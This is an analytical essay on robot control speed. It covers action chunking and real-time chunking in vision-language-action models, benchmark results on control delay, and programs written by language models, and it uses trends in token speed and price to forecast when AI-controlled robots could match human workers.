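The commands from one run form an action chunk. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) puts the chunk size for the company's VLAs, such as π0.5, at 50 actions, or one second of movement. π0.5 starts from a grid of random numbers with one row per action, and adjusts the whole grid in a few passes until the rows describe a movement. All 50 actions are therefore ready at once, whereas a language model would have to write 50 commands as text, one after another. The robot's controller then takes one row from the grid every 20 milliseconds.

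Every action in a chunk depends on the same camera images, so the robot can't respond to changes that happen during the chunk. If somebody moves a cup just after the cameras take those images, all 50 actions still direct the robot to where the cup was.

Most systems therefore execute only the first part of a chunk before they switch to a newer one. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software that runs VLAs on many kinds of processor, tested how long that part should be, using 50 simulated attempts per setting with SmolVLA, a small open-source VLA. The robot succeeded 49 times when it executed 16 of each chunk's 50 actions. It succeeded only 19 times when it executed all 50, even though the computer then produced about three times as many actions per second of computing. Executing just one action per chunk led to 41 successes, possibly because successive chunks can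 follow different plans, and switching between them often makes the movement erratic.

### Stop and wait

The simplest way to run chunks is to stop between them. The robot executes $S$ actions, holds its position for $L$ seconds while it waits for the model, and then starts on the new chunk. If the actions are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, a full cycle takes $L + S\,\Delta t$ seconds, and the robot executes actions at an average rate of

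$$f = \frac{S}{L + S\,\Delta t}$$

Nguyen and colleagues measured this rate on a UR10e, an industrial arm whose task was to put a cup in a basket. The arm executed 25 actions at 20 Hz, which takes 1.25 seconds, and then waited. They ran the same VLA on four computers, and the slowest took about 33 times as long to reply as the fastest. The second and fourth columns below are calculated from the formula and the measured rates.

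| Delay per chunk | Rate from the formula | Measured rate | Fresh observations per second | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 ms | 18.4 Hz | 17.7 Hz | 0.71 | 15 of 20 |
| 582 ms | 13.6 Hz | 12.8 Hz | 0.51 | 12 of 20 |
| 2.16 s | 7.3 Hz | 7.1 Hz | 0.28 | 12 of 20 |
| 3.65 s | 5.1 Hz | 5.0 Hz | 0.20 | 14 of 20 |

The 33-fold increase in delay cut the rate by a factor of only 3.5 because the 1.25 seconds of movement stayed the same. With no delay, the arm would execute 20 actions a second instead of 17.7, but it would still get new images less than once a second.

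Delay had no clear effect on success. The arm grasped the cup and carried it to the basket in all 80 attempts, and all 27 failures came when it had to release the cup. The researchers also tested ALOHA, a two-armed robot, with added delays of up to two seconds per chunk, and it succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every setting. Ten attempts are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect, but delay should have little effect here because the objects hardly moved unless the robot moved them.

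### Observations, actions and commands

A robot that uses chunks has three rates that are easy to confuse. In *EndoVLA-OOV*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report all three for a robotic endoscope that searches a stomach for a suspicious spot described in words. They tested the robot in artificial stomachs and in organs outside the body. The model takes 70.1 milliseconds to process each set of images, so it can handle 14.27 new observations per second. Each run of the model produces 20 actions, which gives a theoretical 285 actions per second, but the motors receive 20 commands per second.

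The first number is the feedback rate. The 285 is the rate at which the model produces actions, and it shows only that the motors won't run out of commands. The endoscope never moves at that rate because the model starts a new run as soon as it finishes the last, and each new chunk replaces whatever remains of the old one. The motors typically use one or two of every 20 actions.

The UR10e with the fastest computer executes 17.7 commands per second, almost as many as the endoscope's 20, but the endoscope gets new observations about 20 times as often. The endoscope can therefore react faster, a difference that doesn't show up in their control rates.

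Counting actions per second can also make a slower model look faster, because some models produce many actions per run. *vla.simd* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) timed six robot models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Octo-Small took 0.51 seconds per run and produced four actions, or about 8 per second. ACT took 0.92 seconds but produced 100 actions, or about 109 per second. Of these two, only ACT supplied enough actions for a 30 Hz controller. But a robot that executed all 100 of ACT's actions at that rate would move for more than three seconds without using new images.

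### Computing while moving

A robot wastes time when it stops to wait for its model. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a 20 Hz robot that executes eight actions and then stands still for three steps while π0.5 computes. The pauses can also cause mistakes, because they don't appear in the demonstrations a VLA learns from.

The obvious remedy is to start the next run while the robot still has actions left, but the new chunk may conflict with the motion already under way. Suppose the old chunk takes an arm over the top of an obstacle. The new chunk may go underneath, either because the new images led the model to that route or because the model started from different random numbers. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm is already on its way over, and a sudden switch would jerk it downwards. Averaging the two plans could send it straight into the obstacle. In *Real-Time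 Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) tried averaging on real robots with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, and the arms shook so much that they triggered the protective stop.

Their alternative is real-time chunking, which fixes the actions the robot will execute while the model computes and generates the rest to fit them. For example, a robot might have executed 25 actions of a 50-action chunk, with the actions 20 milliseconds apart. The system takes new images and starts another run of the model. It predicts that this run will take as long as the slowest recent one, say 120 milliseconds, or six actions. The robot will execute actions 26 to 31 of the old chunk in that time whatever the model produces, so the algorithm makes them the first six actions of the new chunk.

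The model then fills in the other 44, much as photo software fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings. For the first 19 of these, which the old chunk also covers, the algorithm pulls the new plan towards the old one, strongly at first and then less and less. The last 25 actions are entirely new. When the run finishes, the robot continues with the seventh action of the new chunk.

This can hide only a limited delay. A new chunk loses its first actions to the computation that produced it, and the remaining ones have to last through the next computation. If the delay is $d$ control steps and the chunk has $H$ actions, then

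$$2d \le H$$

With a one-second chunk, the delay can be at most half a second. Astra's median request in the hour-long real-robot trials took about 25 seconds. At that delay, it would have to plan chunks at least 50 seconds long, each from a single set of images, and few scenes stay predictable for that long.

For a VLA, half a second is plenty. Physical Intelligence published this breakdown of the delay for a model with 3 billion parameters, which runs on a separate computer:

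| Source of delay | Static robot | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network | 6.9 ms | 21 ms |
| Image resizing | 1.4 ms | 11 ms |
| Other | 3.0 ms | 9.7 ms |
| Total | 108 ms | 139 ms |

The model takes the same time in both cases, so the mobile robot's extra 31 milliseconds come entirely from the network and the other steps. Even if the model took no time, the mobile robot would still have a delay of about 42 milliseconds, or two control steps.

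Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 milliseconds to these delays to imitate a larger model or a distant server. They compared the methods on six real tasks, including folding laundry, plugging in an Ethernet cable and lighting a candle with a match. With stop-and-wait, the robots got less done per minute each time the delay rose. With real-time chunking, they did not slow measurably, even when the total delay on the mobile robot reached a third of a second. Real-time chunking also made faster progress when the researchers left the pauses out of the timing, which suggests that the pauses had been causing mistakes. It had a large advantage in lighting the candle, the only task in which the robot could not try again.

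The method's extra computation raised the model's time per run from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra computation by training the model to continue from actions that are already fixed. This cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, and the robot made espresso and built cardboard boxes about as well as before.

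Both versions make the movement smooth, but each chunk still depends on images recorded before the computation began. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that uses the robot's upcoming movements to predict how the scene will look once the chunk is ready. This should help with changes the robot causes itself, but probably not with a person who reaches in and takes the cup.

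### Which tasks suffer from delay

The strongest evidence on moving objects comes from *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November. A simulated arm performs four tasks in which the target travels round a closed path at constant speed. The researchers varied the target's speed and the delay, and ran 200 attempts at each setting. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are for π0.5 with stop-and-wait, executing five actions at a time at 20 Hz.

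When the target moved at one millimetre per second, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. At 10 centimetres per second, roughly a tenth of a slow walking pace, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success at setting a bowl down on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking a bowl up from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Delay causes failures in two ways. First, the robot acts on old images. The bowl has to land within about 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. Second, the arm stops while it waits. Dropping a package into a basket with a 12-centimetre opening needs little precision, but at a delay of 200 milliseconds the pauses slowed the arm's approach by 34%, and the arm fell behind the moving basket.

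Wen and colleagues found that a delay has much the same effect as a faster target, and fitted a formula for the size of the effect in each task. The last column applies their formula to a target moving at 10 centimetres per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds.

| Task | Main cause of failures from delay | Equally hard target speed without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Set a bowl on a moving plate | old images and pauses | 14.6 cm/s |
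| Pick a bowl up from a moving cabinet | old images | 12.6 cm/s |
| Drop a package into a moving basket | pauses | 12.8 cm/s |
| Pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet | pauses | 15.3 cm/s |

The formula predicted π0.5's success rates with a typical error of about 6 percentage points. It worked poorly for another VLA, GR00T N1.7, which often failed on targets that started in unfamiliar places, even when they barely moved.

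A robot that keeps moving while its model computes does not have to pause, which helped most on tasks where pauses caused failures. With the basket moving at 10 centimetres per second and a delay of 200 milliseconds, computing while moving raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57% to 92%, but GR00T N1.7's by only two percentage points. On the two bowl tasks, which depend more on fresh images, it did not reliably make up for a 200-millisecond delay.

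Those tasks need more frequent observations as well as a faster model. A robot that executes five actions per image at 20 Hz acts on images that are 100 milliseconds old on average, even if the model responds instantly. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the robot could update its plan at every step, and its success rate with a plate moving at 12.5 centimetres per second rose from 51.5% to 70.0%.

A powerful processor far from the robot can control it less well than a weaker one nearby, because the connection adds delay. Wen and colleagues compared several computers on a task with a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres per second, using the best method for each computer's delay. With a consumer graphics card connected by Wi-Fi, the delay was 38 milliseconds and the robot succeeded 95% of the time. With a datacentre processor on a slow cloud connection, the delay was 218 milliseconds and the success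 rate was 41.5%. With a processor on the robot itself, the delay was 73 milliseconds and the success rate was 84.5%.

No single rate is therefore fast enough for every task. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) call 10 runs per second acceptable and 100 high performance, but they chose these thresholds by comparing them with camera frame rates and did not test them on tasks. The benchmark results are also limited because they come mainly from simulation, and the three VLAs were trained on demonstrations with still objects. Models trained on moving objects might tolerate more delay.

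### A program that runs without the model

A general-purpose model that needs several seconds per answer is too slow for any of these methods, but it can write a controller that runs the robot. To keep a ball in the middle of a tray, for example, a program could find the ball in the camera image 50 times a second and tilt the tray against the ball's drift. The model might need a minute to write the program, but the model's speed doesn't matter once the program is running.

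A chunk is a list of movements fixed when the model's run ends, but a program can respond to every new measurement, so its feedback rate depends on the sensors and the program. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a program controls the robot at the full control rate during each attempt, and the model works only between attempts. It studies the result and some of the images from the last attempt, then writes a new program for the next one.

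Models tend to choose this route themselves when time is short. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let general-purpose models choose whether to control simulated robots directly, write programs or train policies. When the simulator paused for the models to think, they controlled the robot directly in 61% of sampled attempts. When the simulator kept running, they used a program in 97% of attempts, and in 82% the program ran the control loop.

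The programs didn't fully make up for the lost pauses. On 54 tasks that had both versions, Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 in real time. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. All three did worse in real time, but the exact numbers are uncertain because each model had one attempt per task.

Some skills are also hard to write as rules. One task was a football match that required the model to control two humanoid robots joint by joint. The models won none of 20 matches with walking programs they wrote by hand. In a second version, which supplied a graphics processor and training software, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches, all with trained policies. Astra won 10–8 with a trained policy and lost 3–13 with a hand-written one. The second version also included an example of how to train, so the hardware may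 not account for all of the improvement.

A program can handle only what its author anticipated. *VLCP* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for this, because they called the model only once, before the robot moved. Its own system calls the model again at short intervals. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated calls help. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were given ready-made tools, such as one that reaches for an object, grasps it, carries it, puts it down and withdraws without another call to the model. The models succeeded in 24% of attempts at five simulated tasks when they wrote a whole program from these tools in advance, and in 56% when they saw the result of each tool before choosing the next.

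For Astra, the extra decisions raised the average time per attempt from 7.0 to 9.4 minutes. When Astra controlled every movement directly, attempts averaged 13.8 minutes and only 16% succeeded. These figures are rough, with 25 attempts per model and method, but they suggest that consulting a slow model is well worth the extra time between movements but not during every movement.

Ge and colleagues also had a real robot put a block in a bowl. It finished 2.4 times faster than a directly controlled robot in published runs, apparently Robocurve's, which would mean about a minute instead of two and a half. But the robots were different, and Robocurve had capped its arm at 25% of full speed, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

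### When a slow model is enough

A rough test is how far the target can move before the robot acts on what it saw. If the target moves at speed $v$ and the robot can miss by at most a distance $e$, it should act on images no older than about $e/v$. For the bowl and the plate, a tolerance of 3 centimetres and a speed of 10 centimetres per second give a limit of 0.3 seconds, which a VLA can meet. Astra, at 25 seconds per command, could handle only a plate that moves at about one millimetre per second, the speed at which the plate in the benchmark was practically still.

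The limit is somewhat looser when the target moves steadily, because the model can aim where the target will be. But a belt moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 2.5 metres in 25 seconds, so a 1% error in its estimated speed puts the hand 2.5 centimetres off.

A slow model is enough by itself when objects stay still and a delay is acceptable, as with Robocurve's block or a laboratory's sample trays overnight. It is also enough when paired with a faster layer that receives fresh sensor data and handles everything urgent. That layer can be a VLA, a trained policy or a program that the slow model wrote.

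A fast control program is not enough when the robot has to respond quickly to something only the large model can recognise. In the simulated kitchen where Astra charred the egg, a program could have checked the pan 50 times a second, but somebody would first have had to define in code what a set egg looks like. Such a job needs a faster large model, or a small one that has learned to make the same judgement.

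## Whether a trend in model speed yields a date

To estimate a date from the trend in model speed, a forecaster needs to know how much faster models must become and how quickly their speed is improving. The required speedup is fairly clear for a legged robot, since language models would have to issue joint commands 200 to 400 times faster than they do now. The rate of improvement is much less certain, and the date depends on it more.

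### How the year depends on the rate

If speed doubles every $D$ years, closing a gap of $G$ times takes

$$t = D \log_2 G$$

The table applies this to the legged robot and to two other gaps. The doubling times are assumptions, not measurements.

| What has to speed up | Gap | Doublings | Years, doubling every 6 months | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
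| Robocurve's block, from 150 seconds to 5 | 30× | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Joint commands, from 0.4 Hz to 83 Hz | about 200× | 7.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Joint commands, from 0.2 Hz to 83 Hz | about 400× | 8.6 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 17.3 |
| Joint commands, from Astra's 25-second requests | about 2,000× | 11 | 5.5 | 11 | 22 |

If speed doubles every six months from September 2026, a gap of 200 to 400 times closes around the end of 2030. If it doubles every year, the gap closes in 2034 or 2035, and if it doubles every two years, in the early 2040s. To close the gap by the middle of 2029, speed would have to double about every four months. The block is easier, and with a six-month doubling time the arm would match a person's pace on it in early 2029, close to the date critics attribute to Robocurve. With a two-year doubling time, that would take until 2036.

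An error in the gap changes the forecast date less than an error in the rate does. If the gap is twice as large as the forecaster thought, the date is one doubling time later, whereas if the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI and others have measured many AI trends, but there seems to be no fitted trend for the speed of a single stream, only separate figures. The August 2025 figures in the table below come from the blog of Willison (2025), a programmer who records new models. Willison (2026) gives the speeds of DiffusionGemma and the improved Codex-Spark, and Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* gives the other figures for early 2026. The GPT-4o figure is the one Ling and colleagues used, and the two Astra figures are from Latent Space and Vercel.

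| Date | Model | Tokens per second, one stream |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | close to 100 |
| August 2025 | Kimi K2, standard and "turbo" | 10 and 40 |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-Coder on Cerebras chips | 2,000 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, normal and fast mode | 65 and 170 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 65 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000, later 1,200 |
| June 2026 | DiffusionGemma | at least 500 |
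| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 33 to 47 |

OpenAI's leading models went from about 100 tokens per second to 65 and then to 33–47. A line through those three points slopes downwards and never reaches 83 Hz. A line from the same starting point, GPT-4o, to Qwen3-Coder on Cerebras rises twentyfold in about a year. Neither line is a real trend, because each joins different models on different machines. But the first seriously weakens the assumption that the best models get steadily faster. Companies can use better hardware to run larger models or serve more users per processor, and it looks as if they often have.

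Customers can also buy speed. Anthropic's fast mode runs the same Opus 4.6 about two and a half times faster for six times the normal price, according to Willison. OpenAI got a much larger speedup by switching to Spark, which Goedecke calls notably less capable than the full GPT-5.3-Codex.

Specialised chips are already fast enough for some robots. Generating joint torques for a four-legged robot would take about 4,000 tokens per second, and Cerebras reached half of that in 2025. The start-up Taalas, which builds a model's parameters directly into the chip, reaches about 16,000, though with a small, old Llama model. Nobody has yet reached the necessary speed with a model as capable as Astra, and a trend in token speed can't show when somebody will.

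Confident estimates of a maximum speed have been no more accurate than confident extrapolations of a trend. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that a typical large model needs about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token, at roughly 100 microseconds each, which gives 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. The estimate assumed that operators want to keep their processors busy. Cerebras soon reached 40 times that speed.

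The only related trend that is both steep and well measured is in total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models more than triples each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. Part of that growth comes from building more data centres, which doesn't make one robot's stream any faster. The formula therefore shouldn't use this rate, which would give a legged robot its 83 Hz in 2031 or 2032.

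### Where faster writing stops helping

Even if token speed kept rising steadily, robot speed would level off because the fixed delays remain. If they make up half a second of a 5-second decision, nine doublings of token speed would let the robot decide only about ten times as often. The network delay on Physical Intelligence's mobile robot would alone exceed the 12 milliseconds a legged robot has for each command.

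Hardware sets a second limit, because token speed can rise by less than memory bandwidth does. For a single stream, the two should rise in proportion, since generating each token requires reading the model's parameters from memory again. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested this on four NVIDIA processors, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of some VLAs. The fastest processor, the H100, has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the slowest, the L4. With one of the models, the time per token fell only from 62.3 to 14.8 milliseconds, a factor of 4.2. The L4 used 81% of its bandwidth and the H100 used 27%. Two processors in between, the L40S and the A100, ran the model at about the same speed, although the A100 has more than twice the bandwidth.

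Chen attributes this mainly to overhead. For each token, the computer has to start a long series of small calculations on the processor, and faster memory doesn't reduce the time it takes to start them. To test this, Chen recorded the series once and had the processor replay it, which made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The result supports the explanation, but replaying the series saved only about 3 of the 11 milliseconds by which the H100 exceeded its theoretical minimum time, so something else must account for most of the gap.

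Across these processors, doubling the bandwidth raised the speed by about 50%. If bandwidth doubled every two years and nothing else changed, closing the 200- to 400-fold gap would take 26 to 29 years. The four processors are not successive generations of one product, so this calculation is only a rough warning against inferring stream speed from a chip's specifications.

Software can matter as much as the chip. Storing a model's parameters in a quarter of the space should let the processor fetch them about four times faster. Chen tested three software packages that compress parameters this way, all on the cheap L4. One cut the time per token from 62.3 to 59.4 milliseconds, another to 45.2 and the third to 17.4, which is nearly as fast as the H100 without compression. Such progress comes in jumps when somebody writes better code, and hardware trends don't predict it.

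Splitting a model across more processors also helps speed it up, but the processors must exchange results many times for each token. Epoch AI calls the network delay between processors a critical bottleneck for fast inference.

### How many tokens a decision takes

Longer reasoning can cancel out both faster token generation and lower prices per token. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of falling AI prices, notes that reasoning models can be cheaper per token and still cost more overall because they generate more tokens.

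The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post that retells findings by Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to get about 27% right. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low-effort setting reached the same score with 5 million. For a robot, a reduction that large would have the same effect as three doublings of token speed in eight months. But o4-mini was running at full effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort, so the comparison applies to tasks that models could already do. On tasks at the limit of what models can do, people will probably let the newest ones use more tokens.

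GPT-6 Astra's token savings vary widely by task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tasks, but only about 10% fewer on a broader set of tests. Neither figure comes from a test with a robot, and a forecaster who applied the first to robots would predict a much earlier date than one who applied the second.

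Computer use may be a better guide, because the model looks at a screen, acts and looks again, much as it does with a camera and an arm. In simulations by OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often (72.6% compared with 65.7%). Task speed nearly doubled in one release, even though Astra does not generate tokens quickly.

### Shortcuts that no trend line contains

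One can argue for much faster models from specific engineering techniques rather than from a trend. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern starts from a program that a Llama model on Cerebras chips finished in 1,500 milliseconds and lists ways to shorten that time. Developers could train a smaller model to imitate the large one, merge layers so that fewer steps run in sequence, and enlarge the vocabulary so that each token represents more text. They could also compress the model's reasoning, or run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best. Engineers could then build the finished model into a chip and cool it enough to run at extreme clock speeds. Gwern would not be surprised if all of this combined cut the time to 10 milliseconds.

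That is a 150-fold gain, which closes most of the gap for a legged robot, and 10 milliseconds is within the 12 that its joints allow. The list is a convincing argument that physics doesn't rule out fast models, and Spark and Taalas are early examples of two of its items. But it doesn't yield a date, because Gwern gives no timetable, the listed gains may not multiply neatly, and both examples gave up capability for speed. A robot also has to get images to the model, which Gwern's task didn't require.

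He also argues that speed, the quality of the mechanism and the intelligence of the controller can partly replace one another in control. A more intelligent controller can work with fewer commands per second, so 83 Hz isn't a fixed requirement for every walking robot, and the gap could shrink.

Fewer failed attempts also save time, even if the model writes no faster. In Playground's projection for the hardest real-robot tasks, if success rises from one in ten to nine in ten within a year, the time per completed task falls from 30 minutes to about 3, although each attempt takes as long as it does now. At the slower pace of the past two years, success would reach only about a quarter, and each completed task would take 12 minutes and cost $46. The same data therefore support time estimates that differ fourfold after only one year.

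Better feedback can have a similar effect. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes RoboColiseum tests in which researchers stopped telling a general-purpose model how far each movement had missed its target. The model's average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and its time per task rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. The model was therefore almost twice as fast with that one line of feedback as without it.

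The largest shortcut is to run the robot without generating tokens while it moves. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that a two-armed robot used to perform eight tasks without the model. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, 30 per task, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). For tasks like these, the gap of 200 to 400 times doesn't affect the date. A forecaster needs to know which jobs such programs can do, which can't be inferred from token speed.

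### From 99 cents a block to a wage

One can extrapolate cost in the same way. Astra cost Robocurve about 99 cents for each block that ended up in the bowl. Suppose a person earns $20 an hour and moves a block every five seconds. That is 720 blocks an hour at about 2.8 cents each, so the model would have to become about 36 times cheaper to match that.

Unlike stream speed, prices have measured trends. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. A 36-fold fall would take about a year and seven months at the slowest rate and six months at the fastest. *The Price of Progress* finds lower rates, partly because it counts all the tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. At the 5-fold to 10-fold a year in gu-log's headline, the block's cost would fall to the person's in 2028.

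This supports an early date better than anything in the speed figures. The block task requires a fixed level of skill that Astra already has, and smaller, cheaper models tend to catch up with such levels. The puzzle piece is different, because even Astra could rarely place it. If a job always needs the newest model, the price may not fall at all. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that at maximum effort Astra cost 75% more per task on its broader index, for the same score.

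How engineers connect the model can change the cost more than a year of falling prices does. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) reports an NVIDIA study of Astra on simulated manipulation tasks. The best set-up succeeded 74.8% of the time and cost $36.40 per success. A simpler one succeeded 66.3% of the time, cost $1.96 per success, and used about 1/190 as many tokens. Over a thousand attempts, the better set-up would finish 85 more tasks, at about $300 for each extra success.

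The more expensive set-up used 190 times as many tokens as the cheaper one but cost only 19 times as much. It averaged about $1.20 per million tokens, compared with about $12 for the cheaper one. This is probably because of caching, since OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for new input and $1 for input it has stored. A forecast that multiplies tokens by a single price can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

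Even if tokens were free, the robot would still cost more than the person at its current speed, because the arm costs money too. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Chaddha and Minevich (2026) ask which figure is right. At $2 an hour, an arm that takes 2.5 minutes per block costs 8 cents a block before tokens, three times as much as the person. To match the person's cost, it would have to finish a block every 50 seconds. At $35 an hour, it would have to finish one every 2.9 seconds, which is faster than the person works. The date when the robot matches the person on cost therefore depends on when it becomes fast enough, so a forecaster can't extrapolate cost and speed separately.

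### A date for speed and a date for work

Suppose the trend held anyway and a general-purpose model matched human speed in 2029. That would be a date for speed. Epoch AI judges robots on reliability, speed relative to a person, cost, and transfer to new objects and places, and a job that needs all four has to wait for the last of them:

$$t_{\text{work}} = \max(t_{\text{success}},\ t_{\text{speed}},\ t_{\text{cost}},\ t_{\text{transfer}})$$

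If speed and cost in 2029 reach the levels a job requires, but the arm can't handle unfamiliar objects until 2034, the date for that job is 2034. Even a model that responded instantly in 2027 would not bring that date forward.

Success varied widely by task in the humanoid simulation by Artificial Analysis. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, with perfect scores on the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Faster models could make more attempts at the laundry in an hour, but the number of attempts needed to load one item is still unknown.

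## What evidence would support a date

Forecasters have based dates on robot demonstrations before. Some expected products many years too early, and at least one careful sceptic predicted far too late a date.

### Earlier predictions

Waymo had driverless cars on roads in 2009, but the roboticist Benjie Holson couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024, he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. He says most of those 15 years went into making the cars reliable. A forecast based on the 2009 drives that driverless taxis were five years away would have been wrong by a decade.

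OpenAI's robot hand for Rubik's cubes, which Epoch AI's dataset of robot models dates to October 2019, is a similar case. It could easily have been mistaken for a sign that dexterous robots were close. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, which Huxiu attributes to the cost of robot data. More than six years after the cube, Rivière and Denain's assessment for Epoch AI, *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), still found significant limits in how well robots insert small objects such as keys, even in the laboratory.

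Holson himself made the opposite mistake, underestimating how quickly robots would improve. In September 2025, he published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", 15 household challenges ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He expected robots to complete a few of the easiest in the first month or two and the hardest after a year or more. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 in about three months. They had no force sensors, which Holson had thought they would need to turn a key or spread peanut butter. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

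Holson was wrong about how soon the demonstrations would come, but they were still far from a product. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots averaged only about a 52% success rate across these challenges. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. Three cases are too few to estimate an average delay reliably, but they are a good reason to forecast the first demonstration and the first dependable product separately.

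### Epoch AI's assessment in February 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They left out robots that follow a script or have a remote operator, and therefore most industrial robots in use. For each task, they looked at reliability, speed relative to a person, cost, and transfer to new objects and places.

They then put each task in one of five stages. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have the individual skills, but only under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have most of the required skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions. The last two stages are pilot deployment, which is real use within a limited area or scope, and production deployment, which is commercial use with proven economic value.

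| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Robots in commercial use, over 99% reliable |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Paid deliveries in small zones of a few cities |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | One uncut hour at about 95% accuracy, four times slower than a worker |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Rigid plugs in easy-to-reach ports, 27 seconds each |
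| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot that positions planks while a person drives the screws |

The paper calls transfer to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers tuned for one task in one setting. For example, one of Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Limited transfer matters less in a warehouse, where the operator can design the building around the robot, than in a home, where the robot has to handle new objects such as newly bought pans.

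They think speed matters less. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon. The longer working day makes up for slowness only in the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does 6 hours 40 minutes of human work, nearly a full shift, while one ten times slower does two hours' worth.

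General-purpose models were slower still. Astra took about 30 times as long as a person with Robocurve's block. At that rate, it would need 20 hours to do 40 minutes of human work. Speed is therefore a serious obstacle for robots that Astra controls directly. But most of the specialised robots still hadn't left the laboratory, even though they were much faster.

A general-purpose model has since outperformed specialised robot models on transfer. In the RoboDojo tests by Zhang and colleagues, Astra succeeded in 30.5% of attempts on the tasks that test generalisation, compared with 17% for the best of the nine highest-ranked robot models. On tasks with open-ended instructions, Astra led by 31% to about 4%. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts, compared with about 20% for the best robot model. Astra therefore does better on the kinds of task that specialised robots handled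 worst, but a 31% success rate is still far too low for production.

### A task, a threshold and enough attempts

Rivière and Denain's furniture task is a better model for a forecast than "useful physical work by 2029", which can't turn out wrong because almost any robot does something useful. In their task, a robot has to assemble something comparable to a particular IKEA dressing table, without having trained on that product, in at most four times the average person's time. The result has to be sturdy enough for normal use.

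The threshold depends on the job, so a robot could be ready for a home but not for a warehouse. They require over 99% reliability for warehouse picking, but they think a home robot that did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability could open a large market even at about $20,000.

Higher thresholds take more attempts to check. Showing that a robot succeeds 99% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and few studies run that many on one real task. Robocurve's own follow-up to the block experiment is larger than the original but still has this problem. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine general-purpose models at 15 combinations of reasoning effort and service speed. Each made 20 attempts at each of six tasks on a real two-armed robot:

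- stacking bowls
- putting three objects in a safe and closing it
- sorting objects
- capping a pen
- packing and pouring fruit
- standing up bottles

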